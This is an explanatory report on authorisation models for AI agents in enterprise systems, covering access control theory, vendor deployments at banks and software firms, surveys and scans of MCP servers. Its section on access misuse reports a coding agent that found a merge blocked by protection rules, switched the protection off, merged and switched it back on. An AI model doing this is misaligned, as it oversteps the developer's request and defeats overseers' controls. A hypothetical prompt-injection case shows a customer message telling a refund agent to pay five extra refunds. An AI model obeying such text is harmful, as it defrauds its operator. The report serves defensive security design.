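# Authorisation models for AI agents with access to sensitive enterprise systems

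## Authorisation before AI agents: roles, attributes, tokens and capabilities

Authorisation is the part of computer security that determines which actions an identified party may take on which resources. Operating systems, databases and business applications all do it, mostly using ideas that are decades old. An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools to reach a goal. Companies now let such agents read customer records, move money and change code, mostly under access rules written for employees and conventional programs.

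A hypothetical retailer keeps 2 million customer records. Its human support staff share a role that lets them read every record and pay refunds of up to $500 each. The retailer adds an AI agent to handle 400 refund requests a day. For each request, the agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, and pays or declines the refund. The quickest way to authorise the agent is to give it the support role.

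### Who is asking, and what they may do

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation decides whether to allow it. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), published by the US standards agency NIST, keeps the two strictly separate. A support employee at this retailer who types the right password has authenticated, but she is not authorised to refund $600.

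A principal is a party that can hold permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder called it "the unit of accountability in a computer system" in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Principals include programs as well as people. Hu and colleagues allow for autonomous services and applications, but add that a computer should perform every operation on behalf of a person or organisation with the authority for it.

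Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, gave the standard picture of authorisation, the access matrix. Each row stands for a domain, which is roughly a principal together with its powers, and each column for an object that needs protection. The cell where they meet lists what that principal may do to that object. Here is a matrix for three of the retailer's principals, again invented, with the agent in the support role:

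| Principal | Customer records | Refund service | Sales report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support employee | read | pay up to $500 | none |
| Refund agent | read | pay up to $500 | none |
| Nightly reporting program | read | none | write |

Lampson's matrix also covers rights to change the matrix. The owner of a file can add rights to it for others, and a mark called the copy flag lets the holder of a right pass it on. Lampson argued that without the flag, nobody could stop a faulty subordinate program from giving access away.

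### Four ways to store or compute the matrix

Storing the full matrix is impractical. The retailer's table would have more than 2 million columns if each customer record counted as its own object, and most cells in a real system are empty. Systems therefore store the same information in other forms.

An access control list stores a column of the access matrix. The refund service would keep a list with two entries, the support employee and the refund agent, and check each requester's name against it. Hu and colleagues point out that the owner adds names in advance, and that users accumulate privileges over the years unless someone remembers to remove their names.

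Capabilities store a row of the access matrix, which lists what one subject may do. A capability is an unforgeable ticket that names an object and proves that whoever presents it may use that object in a certain way. The refund agent would hold two, one for reading customer records and one for paying refunds. The refund service would not look up the agent's name, because holding the ticket is enough to authorise the request.

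Role-based access control (RBAC) grants permissions to job roles and assigns principals to those roles. David Ferraiolo and Richard Kuhn proposed the general model in 1992, and NIST's FAQ, *Role Based Access Control*, gives its three rules. A user needs an active role to do anything beyond logging in. The user must be authorised to take that role. The user can carry out a transaction only if the active role permits it. RBAC simplifies administration because roles in an organisation stay fairly stable while people and permissions change all the time. At the retailer, one role assignment gives the agent everything in the first row of the table.

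The words "only if" in that last rule mean that a role is necessary for access but need not be sufficient, so designers can add conditions. NIST discusses the example of a doctor who may open a patient's chart only as that patient's attending doctor. RBAC can accommodate this condition, but the standard leaves the method to designers.

Attribute-based access control (ABAC) decides each request by applying rules to attributes of the user, the resource, the action and the circumstances, instead of looking up a stored permission. In an example from Hu and colleagues, all nurse practitioners in the cardiology department may view the medical records of heart patients. A new nurse practitioner gets access as soon as the hospital records her post and department, without anyone editing the rule. The retailer could write a rule that lets support principals pay refunds of up to $500 on orders less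 than 30 days old.

Lists and roles are in some ways special cases of ABAC, since identity and role are each one attribute. ABAC adds conditions that roles express badly, such as location or recent training. A company that tries to capture every combination of conditions with roles ends up with a great many small ones, a problem known as role explosion. But with ABAC, someone has to define the attributes, assign them to every user and resource, and keep them accurate, and a rule that depends on a wrong order date gives a wrong answer.

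Whichever form the permissions take, a policy decision point determines whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point blocks the request or lets it through. If the agent asks to refund $620, the enforcement point in front of the refund service holds the request and sends its details to the decision point. The decision point fetches the attributes it needs, applies the $500 limit and returns a refusal, and the enforcement point blocks the request. A company can run one central decision point for many enforcement points, which keeps policy in one place. But this protects only systems behind an enforcement point, so if the agent can also reach the payment database directly, the $500 limit is not enforced there.

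### Keys, service accounts and OAuth tokens

Programs need a way to sign in without a login screen. The retailer's reporting program has a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. It signs in with an API key, a long secret string that it sends with each request. The key is a static credential, which works for anyone who has it, including a thief, until someone changes it.

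Another difficulty arises when a program acts for a person. Applications used to ask for the user's password, and *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems this caused. The application had to store the password and gained far broader access than it needed. The user could cut off one application only by changing the password, which cut off all the others too. A breach of any one application exposed everything the password protected.

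OAuth replaces the password with a token. Hardt's example is a woman who wants a printing service to print photos that she keeps on a photo-sharing site:

1. The printing service (the "client") asks for access to the photos.
2. She signs in to an authorisation server that the photo site trusts, and approves the request. The printing service never sees her password.
3. The authorisation server issues an access token to the printing service.
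4. The printing service presents the token to the photo site, which validates it and hands over the photos.

The token has a limited lifetime and one or more scopes, which are labels for the kind of access it carries. A program can also obtain a token on its own behalf by presenting its own credentials, as the nightly reporting program could. The refund agent might receive a token that lasts an hour, with one scope for reading customer records and another for issuing refunds. These scopes do not determine whether a particular customer deserves a particular refund.

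OAuth is a protocol for authorisation only. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), still a draft in September 2026, refers developers who need to authenticate users to companion protocols such as OpenID Connect. It also describes how OAuth simplifies access checks, which has consequences for agents. Under older arrangements, each server evaluated the access policy on every call. With OAuth, the authorisation server can evaluate the policy once, when it creates the token, and the other servers then need only check that the token is valid.

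### Least privilege, complete mediation and the confused deputy

Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms, and two of them apply directly to agents. Least privilege requires every program and every user to work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens investigations, since fewer programs could have misused any given privilege. The refund agent in the support role has far more access than this principle allows. If each of its 400 daily requests concerns one customer, it needs at most 400 records a day, or 0.02% of the 2 million it can read.

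Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that the system therefore needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should be sceptical of any scheme that saves time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since.

An OAuth token is a remembered result of this kind. Suppose the agent receives a one-hour token at 9:00 and the retailer withdraws its permission to pay refunds at 9:10. A refund service that checks only the token's signature and expiry time will keep paying until 10:00. A shorter token lifetime reduces this delay but doesn't eliminate it. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, so tokens can still be acceptable, but a designer who uses them should know how long the delay is and what an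 agent could do during it.

A program can use even a narrow, well-checked permission on behalf of the wrong party. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The staff also wanted statistics on which language features people used, so they gave the compiler permission to write files in SYSX, where it kept the statistics in (SYSX)STAT.

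The billing records were in the same directory, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. A user who had learned that name gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The compiler did what its programmers intended, and the operating system applied its rule correctly. The problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own licence, and could not indicate which one it was using for which file. Hardy's term "confused deputy" describes a program with legitimate authority that a party without that authority can use.

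Hardy considered the obvious fixes. The compiler could have refused any file name in SYSX, but some users had good reason to write there. It could have refused (SYSX)BILL in particular, but that was not the only sensitive file in the directory. Tymshare added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, then found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy proposed capabilities, which both identify a file and authorise its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, the compiler would use its own capability for the statistics file, and a user without a capability for the billing file could not supply one. Hardy worked for a company that made a capability-based operating system, so he had an interest in this remedy, but his diagnosis is sound whether or not one accepts it.

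### What changes when the program is an agent

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, treats an agent that calls outside services as an ordinary client application and notes that its tools are often wrappers around existing interfaces. A single request from the agent to the refund service is the same kind of call that the support desk's own software would make.

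The agent differs in how it arrives at the call. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST draft (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), describes a loop in which the agent takes in instructions, uses them to gather more material, gives the results to the model, may act, and often repeats the cycle before it responds. For example, a customer writes to the retailer that a kettle arrived broken. The agent reads the message, and the model chooses the order-lookup tool. The agent reads the order, and the model chooses the refund tool and an amount of $40. The agent then reads the confirmation and writes a reply. If the lookup had shown two kettles, the agent might have asked the customer a question instead of issuing the refund.

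Many agents access their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that connects the agent's application, as a client, to servers that offer tools and data sources. MCP relies on OAuth to authorise that access, although South notes that its initial design had no authentication.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, describes the most important difference between conventional systems and agents. In a conventional system, developers fix the possible sequences of calls in code and keep the control logic separate from untrusted data. An agent composes its own sequence at run time, from text that mixes instructions with whatever it has just read. Data can also affect which calls a conventional program makes, but only by selecting among branches that a programmer wrote and a reviewer can inspect. Someone who reads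 the code of the nightly reporting program can therefore list every call it could make and limit its permissions to those calls. Nobody can make such a list for the refund agent, and Booth and colleagues pose to industry the open question of how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

Without that list, it is also harder to write the grant, which is the authority that a person or organisation delegates to an agent for a task, together with its conditions. A grant is narrower than the set of tools the agent can reach. Zhou and Zhang note that the available tools show what an agent can invoke, while authorisation governs what it may do.

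Mixing instructions and data also makes prompt injection possible, in which someone places text in material an agent reads and the agent treats it as instructions. Suppose the message about the kettle ends with a line telling the agent to refund the customer's last five orders as well. The model receives that line in the same stream of text as the retailer's own directions, and may follow it. This is Hardy's confused deputy, but the person supplying the input has more control. The Tymshare user could choose only a file name, whereas the customer's text can influence which tools the agent calls, in what order and with what values. If each of the five orders cost less than $500, all five refunds fall within the support role, and the enforcement point allows them.

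## Which deployments give agents customer data, financial systems and code

An agent's access limits the damage that an instruction hidden in a customer's message can do. By late 2026, companies were using agents in customer databases, office email, payment operations and source code. A few had published enough detail to show how an agent signs in and what it can change.

Booth and colleagues proposed three enterprise uses for NIST to study. Workforce agents help staff with everyday tasks such as managing calendars, writing policy documents and recommending decisions, and they need delegated access to several data sources at once. Security agents analyse security information and either recommend a response or carry it out. They pose a higher risk because that information is sensitive. Development agents help to write and release software, so someone has to decide what they may do inside an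 automated deployment pipeline. The list has no separate entry for payments and accounting, although banks have published some of the most detailed cases.

Five facts about a deployment matter for authorisation: which systems the agent reaches, whether it can write to them or only read, whose identity it acts under, which steps a person approves, and whether the company has only announced the agent, is piloting it or runs it in production. Much of the public evidence on agents' access to customer data comes from software vendors' manuals, which show what a customer could configure but not necessarily what any particular customer did.

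### Customer records and office files

Salesforce sells software that companies use to store customer records, and it runs its own agent, Agentforce, on its help site and support phone line. Fisher (2026) reported in *Salesforce’s AI Agents Are Now Outworking Its Human Support Teams* that the agent had handled 4 million inquiries in 15 months without human help, twice as many as human staff handled. Salesforce describes the agent's answers as grounded in "unified data", but that description doesn't specify which customer records the agent reads or whether it can change them. An agent that serves the public can have its own user account instead of using an employee's, and Salesforce's *org create agent-user* documents a command that creates one.

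Salesforce's *Give Users Access to Create and Update Records with Agentforce Coworker* describes an assistant that works for a signed-in employee and can create and change customer records once an administrator has switched this ability on. The assistant uses the employee's permissions, but the software checks them only when she confirms the action. If she lacks the necessary permission, the change fails. One command can cover up to 15 records, so a single confirmation may approve 15 changes.

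A company can also connect an agent that Salesforce did not build, as Salesforce's *Headless Doesn’t Mean Ungoverned* explains for its Headless 360 product. The employee signs in through OAuth, and the agent receives a token that it uses to make every call under her identity. The token needs one scope that gives the agent access to Salesforce's MCP servers and another that lets it keep working without asking her to sign in again. Her Salesforce permissions, rather than these scopes, determine whether the agent can read or delete a contact.

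Salesforce says that in older integrations, a program could do only what a defined interface exposed, whereas an outside agent gets whatever rights the employee has to create, read, update and delete data, and decides for itself how to use them. The company therefore advises customers to list the agent's actions and grant only the permissions those actions need. In its example, a business connects Anthropic's model Claude to identify customers and read their case histories. Claude needs to read accounts, contacts and some fields of past cases, but with a customer service representative's permissions it would also see the sales pipeline, billing data and internal notes.

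This is good advice, but it is hard to reconcile with the rule that the agent runs as the employee. If a representative needs billing data for her own work, an agent that signs in as her gets it too. To give the agent less access, the business would need a second account for her or a further control on individual tool calls. Salesforce sells such a control, called Agent Fabric. The company rejects a service account shared by all agents, because every call would run as one identity. The business would lose each user's access limits and the record of who was behind each action.

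ServiceNow, whose software many companies use to handle requests to their IT and support departments, lets administrators choose between two identities for an agent, which its *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* calls the dynamic user and the AI user. An agent that runs as a dynamic user takes on the identity of whoever started it. Administrators can then apply a role mask, a list of permitted roles, so that the agent keeps only those of the person's roles that are on the list.

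Suppose the hypothetical retailer ran its refund agent this way. A supervisor has roles for refunds, staff rotas and payroll, and the agent's mask lists refunds and order lookup. When she starts the agent, it runs with only the refunds role, the only one on both lists. A workflow that calls the agent can apply its own mask first, and some tools can apply another afterwards. Each mask can only remove roles, so the agent never has more authority than the supervisor.

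An AI user is a fixed account with fixed roles, and no mask applies to it. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* gives the dynamic user as the default and notes that an AI user can hold higher privileges than the person who starts the agent. An access control list determines who may start the agent, and ServiceNow warns that customers often mistake this list for a limit on the agent's actions. An employee on the list who has few permissions can therefore act through a more privileged account, as the Tymshare user did through the compiler. One setting lets everyone, including guests, start an agent. If an administrator combined that setting with a privileged AI user, guests could start an agent that acts with that account's privileges.

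ServiceNow's *Define security controls for an AI agent* describes a checkbox that allows all roles. Administrators with enough access can also tick it to turn off masking for a given agent, but ServiceNow advises against this.

Office assistants reach less orderly data. Microsoft 365 Copilot works inside a company's office software and draws on its mail and files. Microsoft reports that roughly half the workforce at its customer BNY, an American bank, has a Copilot licence. BNY also runs its own AI platform, Eliza, which connects to the bank's Microsoft systems and draws context from Outlook mail, Teams chats, SharePoint files and a customer-record system. Microsoft doesn't say whose identity Eliza uses when it reads this data. A single assistant that helps with calendars and documents can have access to years of correspondence, even though such help sounds like the mildest of NIST's three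 uses.

### Payments, onboarding and ledgers

BNY has disclosed more than most companies about agents that act in financial operations. It calls them digital employees, and each one combines several agents. BNY had over 100 in October 2025, according to Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025), and nearly 140 by the time of Microsoft's account. Each has login credentials, an employee number in the corporate directory and a human supervisor who assigns tasks and reviews output. Robin Vince, the chief executive, told reporters that with a login and an email address such a system "can essentially operate as a human would inside the environment".

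The bank's first digital employee for payments has a narrow job:

1. It reads the vendor's address on a cross-border payment.
2. It consults a mapping service to establish, for example, whether "York" means the city in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia.
3. It checks the country code.
4. It submits the corrected payment for a person to review.

Microsoft, a supplier with an interest in the result, reports that a check that used to take five or six minutes now takes under 30 seconds, and that open payment investigations fell by nearly 80%. The narrow scope was deliberate, because a misrouted payment at BNY can freeze a billion-dollar transfer.

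A second digital employee handles emails from clients asking where their money is. It reads each email, judges its urgency, pulls records from multiple systems, drafts a reply and queues it for a manager. The manager sees the reply before the client does, but only after the agent has read the records.

BNY also limits access by team. It runs several copies of a digital employee and assigns each to one team, so that "no digital employee has broad access to information across the company", as its technology chief told HR Grapevine (2025). This applies least privilege, but the bank has not published what each copy can read or whether it logs in with a password, a key or a short-lived token.

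Every agent at BNY passes through sixteen steps of review boards, compliance gates and risk evaluations before it goes live. This approval of the agent is separate from the payment reviewer's approval of individual actions. Reviewers rejected some correct responses because they were used to the old way of working, so the bank's rejection figures partly reflect reviewers' habits.

Goldman Sachs is at an earlier stage. Its technology chief, Marco Argenti, told CNBC in February 2026 that Anthropic's engineers had spent six months inside the bank helping to build agents for trade accounting and for vetting new clients. OODA Loop's *Goldman Sachs is tapping Anthropic’s AI model to automate accounting, compliance roles* summarises the interview, in which Argenti said he expected to launch the agents "soon" but gave no date. American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding*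 also describes the agents as planned, and both jobs as rules-based work that involves collecting and validating data. Neither article specifies whether the agents will post entries to the books or only prepare them for staff.

In McKinsey's *JPMorgan Chase’s Derek Waldron on building an AI-first bank culture*, JPMorgan's chief analytics officer says nearly a quarter of a million people have access to the bank's AI platform, LLM Suite. The bank adds another data set, application or connection to the platform every few weeks, so a security team that reviewed its access once a year would be working from an outdated list for most of that year.

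Quartz (2026) reported in June that JPMorgan expected to have agents in 2026 that could run for an hour or two without human intervention and work across several programs. The bank is also piloting Smart Cash, an agent that predicts a customer's cash flow and moves money, according to a CNBC report cited in *The Insider Problem* (Brown, 2026). The aim is to shift money automatically between a client's checking account and higher-yielding products, according to chief executive Jamie Dimon, who is quoted in *JPMorgan intends to make money movement easier in 2026* (McDonald, 2026). It is unclear from public statements whether the customer approves each transfer or only the arrangement as a whole.

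Banks also have to deal with agents they did not install, which NIST has left out of its initial project. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that outside agents were signing in to accounts at major US banks with customers' own usernames and passwords, usually with the customers' permission. Many banks could not tell whether the customer had directed a given action. Morgan Stanley began blocking outside agents, though a spokesperson said it had not observed "rogue AI agents" on its platforms. Hong (2026), in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*, reported a similar ban at JPMorgan, which still supports data sharing that customers authorise through approved connections.

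An agent with a customer's password can do everything the customer can. Most banks have allowed read-only access or are moving towards it. In August 2026, Scalable Capital, a German bank, introduced more specific permissions. Its customers can connect ChatGPT, Claude or Grok to analyse a portfolio, set up a savings plan and place trades. The customer must approve each trade, and the assistant cannot make payments or withdraw money.

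Vendors of finance and personnel software use a rule similar to ServiceNow's mask. When an employee asks a Workday agent to act for her, Workday's *Agent Security* limits it to the overlap between her permissions and the skills that administrators have enabled for the agent. Microsoft also computes an overlap for agents in its accounting software, separately for each company whose books the system holds. An accountant who can see only one subsidiary's ledger cannot change the agent's permissions for another's. Microsoft's toolkit for building these agents is a preview, offered in sandbox environments for testing and learning so that experiments do not affect production data.

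### Repositories, pipelines and production

Agents can have different levels of access to code. An agent with write access to a repository, where a program's source files are stored, can change the code, but the changes don't affect the running software until they are released. A build pipeline turns the code into working software and usually holds the credentials to release it. Production access lets an agent act on the live system directly. If a pipeline releases every accepted change automatically, an agent that can approve its own changes effectively has production access.

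BNY's code agent looks for vulnerabilities in the bank's systems, writes a patch and asks a human manager to approve it, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots*. It uses the same kind of login as the payment agents. It is unclear from public accounts who releases the patch after the manager approves it.

Other banks have mostly disclosed who may use coding agents and said little about what the agents may access. Goldman Sachs had encouraged bankers and traders to build their own software with Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's tools. In October 2026 it limited the tools largely to engineers and quantitative specialists, citing productivity and risk management, as PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* (2026) reported.

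Drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Goldman Sachs* that traders had used the tools to monitor clients' trading flows. The traders were therefore using coding tools to process client data, which a list of approved repositories would not have shown. Cornelißen found the bank's reasons unconvincing and thought the problem lay more in rules and training. The restriction, like ServiceNow's access control list, determines who can start the agent. An engineer who keeps the tool may have the same access as before.

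Deutsche Bank gives coding assistants to more than 15,000 developers and holds each of them responsible for the code they commit, PYMNTS reported. This safeguard depends on developers reading each change carefully. MUFG, a Japanese bank, built its own alternative to Claude Code. This could give it more control over the tool's connections, but it has not described them publicly.

Some banks are moving towards agents that do more of a software engineer's job. In June 2026 Goldman was piloting an autonomous software engineering program, according to American Banker's *#3 Marco Argenti gives Goldman Sachs coders an AI helper* (2026). The same month, JPMorganChase's *Innovation for business impact* (2026) described growing use of agents among its engineers and urged them to think beyond coding to the whole development lifecycle. Extending agents beyond coding matters more for authorisation than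 how much code they write, because the later stages of the lifecycle include testing, release and changes to live systems.

### The access facts side by side

"Not stated" means that the fact does not appear in the statements and coverage discussed above. "Available" means that a vendor offers the product, whether or not customers use it.

| Agent | Systems reached | Read or write | Identity | What a person approves | Status |
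|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce's own support agent | Support data; customer records not stated | Answers customers; other writing not stated | Not stated | Nothing, for inquiries it handles alone | Production |
| Agentforce Coworker | Customer records | Creates and updates | Signed-in employee | Creating or updating records | Available |
| Outside agents in Headless 360 | Customer records | Whatever the employee can do | Signed-in employee | Sign-in; later steps not stated | Available |
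| ServiceNow agents | ServiceNow records | Depends on roles | Person who starts the agent, or a fixed AI user | Not stated | Available |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot at BNY | Office software | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Production |
| Eliza at BNY | Mail, chats, files, customer records | Reads; writing not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Production |
| BNY payment agent | Cross-border payments, mapping service | Prepares corrections | Own login | Each corrected payment | Production |
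| BNY client-inquiry agent | Client email, records in multiple systems | Reads and drafts | Own login | Each reply | Production |
| Goldman accounting and onboarding agents | Trade accounting, client vetting | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | In development, February 2026 |
| JPMorgan Smart Cash | Customers' accounts | Moves money | Not stated | Not stated | Pilot |
| JPMorgan long-running agents | Several programs | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Announced for 2026 |
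| Assistants at Scalable Capital | Investment accounts | Trades and savings plans; no payments or withdrawals | Not stated | Each trade | Production |
| Workday agents acting for a user | Personnel and finance records | Depends on permissions and skills | The user, within the agent's skills | Not stated | Available |
| BNY code agent | The bank's code | Writes patches | Own login | Each patch | Production |
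| Claude Code at Goldman | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | In use by engineers and quantitative specialists |
| Coding assistants at Deutsche Bank | Not stated | Help write code | Not stated | Developer answers for each commit | In use |

### Which mistakes a company can undo

Where companies have disclosed an agent's identity, it is usually an employee's own account or one designed to resemble an employee's. The approval steps they have published come at the end of the agent's work, when a person approves the payment, reply, trade, record change or patch. None of these companies describes a person approving what the agent reads before that.

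A read-only agent can still disclose records if it can send email or call an outside web service. JPMorganChase's *Securing the next generation of AI agents* (2026) argues that "confined, read-only agents merit lighter guardrails". It reserves the strongest controls for agents that process untrusted inputs, have access to sensitive data and can also act externally. The argument for lighter guardrails therefore depends on the agent being confined as well as read-only.

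A company cannot undo a disclosure. It can cut off the agent, warn the people affected and ask the recipient to delete the data, but it cannot confirm that every copy is gone. At the hypothetical retailer, the agent can read 2 million customer records (an invented figure), and requiring approval for refunds would not protect them.

A wrong entry in a customer record is often easier to fix than improper viewing of the record. Salesforce recommends that customers turn on field history tracking for everything an agent can modify. The history shows what changed, and staff can use it to restore the earlier value. But they have to notice the error first, and a colleague may already have acted on the wrong value.

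Payments fall between disclosures and record changes in how easily they can be reversed, and recovery depends mostly on who has the money. If Smart Cash moves too much from a customer's checking account into an investment product, the customer still owns the money and the bank can probably move it back, though an overdraft fee or a price change may leave a loss. A payment to a stranger is harder to recover because the recipient may refuse to return it or have already spent it. Again using invented figures, the retailer's agent could pay out at most $200,000 a day if each of its 400 requests led to one refund at the $500 limit. The retailer might recover some of this from customers who want to keep shopping there.

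Code is usually the easiest to restore, because developers keep earlier versions and can put one back within minutes. But restoring an earlier version does not reverse what the faulty one did while it ran. Suppose a coding agent at the retailer raises the refund limit from $500 to $5,000 by mistake, and staff notice a day later. They can correct the limit at once, but they still have to recover each excess refund from the customer who received it. If the mistake had instead exposed customer records to the public, restoring the code would only prevent further copying.

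## How far agents' access extends: surveys, scans and usage records

The companies described so far chose what to publish about their agents. Their accounts don't show how many other companies have given agents similar access, or how often the agents use it. Evidence on both comes from surveys of managers, scans of servers on the internet, logs of agents' actions and collections of reported incidents. The results can look contradictory, partly because they cover different things, including access granted, access used and access misused.

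Access granted is everything an agent's permissions allow it to do, and access used is the part it exercises. Access misused is any use outside the task and conditions set by the agent's owner, even if the permissions allowed it. At the hypothetical retailer (all figures invented), the refund agent can read 2 million customer records and opens about 400 a day. Paying the five extra refunds requested in the kettle message would be misuse, although the agent's role permits them.

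*Most risky AI agent behavior needs no attacker* (Zorz, 2026) describes a case from the logs of Pluto Security, a security vendor. A developer asked a coding agent to merge a change, and the project's protection rules blocked it. The agent switched the protection off, merged the change and switched the protection back on. Its permissions covered every step, but the developer had asked only for the merge.

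### What managers report

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Of these, 70% said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. While 84% said they had visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

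Illumio published the survey, according to *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026). The company sells software that restricts which of a company's systems can connect to each other. It concludes from the survey that companies should restrict what AI can reach, which is also a reason to buy its product. The answers may still be accurate, but Illumio had a commercial interest in which questions it asked and which results it emphasised.

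The 70% figure concerns access that companies have granted, but even a company that only lets AI close routine support tickets could answer yes. Some of the other answers are about willingness. Lagonsin reports that 29% were comfortable letting AI deploy code changes without supervision, and 26% were comfortable letting it grant or revoke access permissions. An agent that can grant permissions can widen its own access or another agent's, but the 26% figure doesn't show how many companies have given AI this ability.

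In the past year, 26% of the survey's respondents had seen an AI agent or tool connect to systems without security approval, 24% had seen AI access data it should not have reached, and 24% had seen it produce or trigger an unauthorised action. The headline figure, that 76% had at least one "AI-related security issue or warning sign", is much broader. It includes the 35% who said AI had recommended something that would have created a security risk if followed, which can happen even when the AI has no access to any system.

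If the 1,100 respondents were a random sample, the 95% margin of error for a share *p* would be 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/1,100). At *p* = 0.5 this is 0.0295, or about 3 percentage points, so the 49% who can audit every action would correspond to between 46% and 52% of all such decision-makers.

That margin accounts only for chance in drawing the sample, not for self-selection, where people who answer differ from people who don't. Suppose that half of all companies had an AI security issue last year, and that managers at those companies were three times as likely as managers elsewhere to answer a survey about it. Three-quarters of the respondents would then report an issue, close to Illumio's 76%. A larger survey with the same response pattern would overstate the rate by the same amount, but with a smaller margin of error.

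The margin also doesn't account for respondents who don't know what their agents do. About half of Illumio's respondents could not audit every action, so they might not know whether an agent had opened a forbidden file. This probably lowers the reported rate of misuse, while self-selection may raise it. The survey provides no good way to tell which effect is larger.

In other surveys, the share of companies reporting problems with agents depends on who answers and what counts as an incident. The analyst firm EMA found that 65% of enterprises had seen agents act beyond their intended scope (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*). The security vendor Trellix surveyed 600 chief information security officers and found insider risk from agents at 95% of companies (Pogorelec, 2026, *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*). Economist Enterprise, with support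 from the data-security company Rubrik, found that 98% of companies had experienced a disruptive agent-related incident, in results published by the news agency AAP. All of its more than 800 respondents already ran agents in live environments, so companies without agents could not lower the figure.

Attitudes to autonomy also vary with the question. In one survey, 77% of companies hesitated to let AI act without human approval (reported in Pogorelec, 2026, *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone*). In another, of 3,600 decision-makers, over half said their AI could act on its own (reported in Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). These results are compatible with Illumio's 70%, because a manager can let an agent make minor decisions alone and still hesitate over major ones.

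Surveys by organisations with no security product to sell are rarer. In March 2026, the consultancy BCG and the expert network GLG surveyed 302 chief information security officers about their existing controls. Only 23% monitored and logged AI agents, 31% managed secrets and rotated tokens (storing credentials securely and replacing them regularly), and 13% governed non-human identities, meaning the accounts and credentials that belong to programs. The percentages may be based on fewer than 302 answers, since one comparison in the same slides uses groups of 18 and 26. Still, Illumio's 84% looks optimistic beside the 23% who monitored and logged agents. Some of those who claimed visibility may have been thinking of general system logs that don't separate agents from other users.

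*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) cites an academic survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had deployed agents. The survey found that 68% restricted their agents, typically to no more than ten steps before a person intervened. People who build agents should know more about their limits than a senior manager does. But we can learn little about an agent's access from its step limit. The retailer's agent needed only to look up the order, issue a refund and reply to the customer to deal with the broken kettle, so a ten-step limit would not have prevented the payment.

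### What scans of servers find

Researchers can measure some access without surveying anyone. For example, they can connect to MCP servers on the public internet and check whether the servers require credentials.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, did this in two steps. They collected 28,715 candidate addresses from search engines that index internet-connected machines, then sent each one the protocol's opening message. They identified 7,973 live MCP servers, and when two researchers reviewed a random 100 of these, they found one false positive. The servers divided as follows:

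| What the server required | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |

The researchers examined a random selection of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations without any apparent sensitive data, so the two-fifths figure does not mean that the same share of companies' business systems is open to strangers. One server was a real customer-records system that its owner had meant to keep internal. Anyone who could connect to it could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses.

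*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 380 of 414 internet-facing servers tested (91.8%) lacked OAuth, compared with about 70% in the larger scan. Selection may explain part of the difference, since an outsider can test an open server more thoroughly than a closed one. Most of the 414 were open or used static tokens, and in the cases the researchers formally reported, the tokens were often predictable or empty. Across a wider pool of 640 servers, they counted 687 tools that were advertised as able to run operating-system commands and required no credentials. Anyone who can reach such a tool can probably do whatever the server's own account can do.

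The choice of hosting platform may matter more than each operator's care. The hosting platform Smithery puts all its servers behind one central OAuth service, so individual operators don't decide whether to require authentication. This explains why *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) found no unauthenticated access among them. Among servers hosted elsewhere, 35% were open, though this is a rough figure because the study examined only seven open servers, which implies about 20 in that group.

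Servers that use OAuth may also implement it badly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in each. The most common flaws, found on 96.6% of the servers, involved dynamic client registration, which lets a new application register with a server without manual approval. However, the researchers could not test another 316 servers because of strict enterprise access controls. Those may well have been among the best protected, so the 119 tested are probably less secure than corporate servers in general.

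An internet scan can show the access that companies have granted, including access they gave to the whole world by mistake, but not whether anybody used it. It also misses servers inside company networks, servers on employees' own computers, and credentials in configuration files and code repositories. A scan therefore probably misses many of the agents that matter most to a company.

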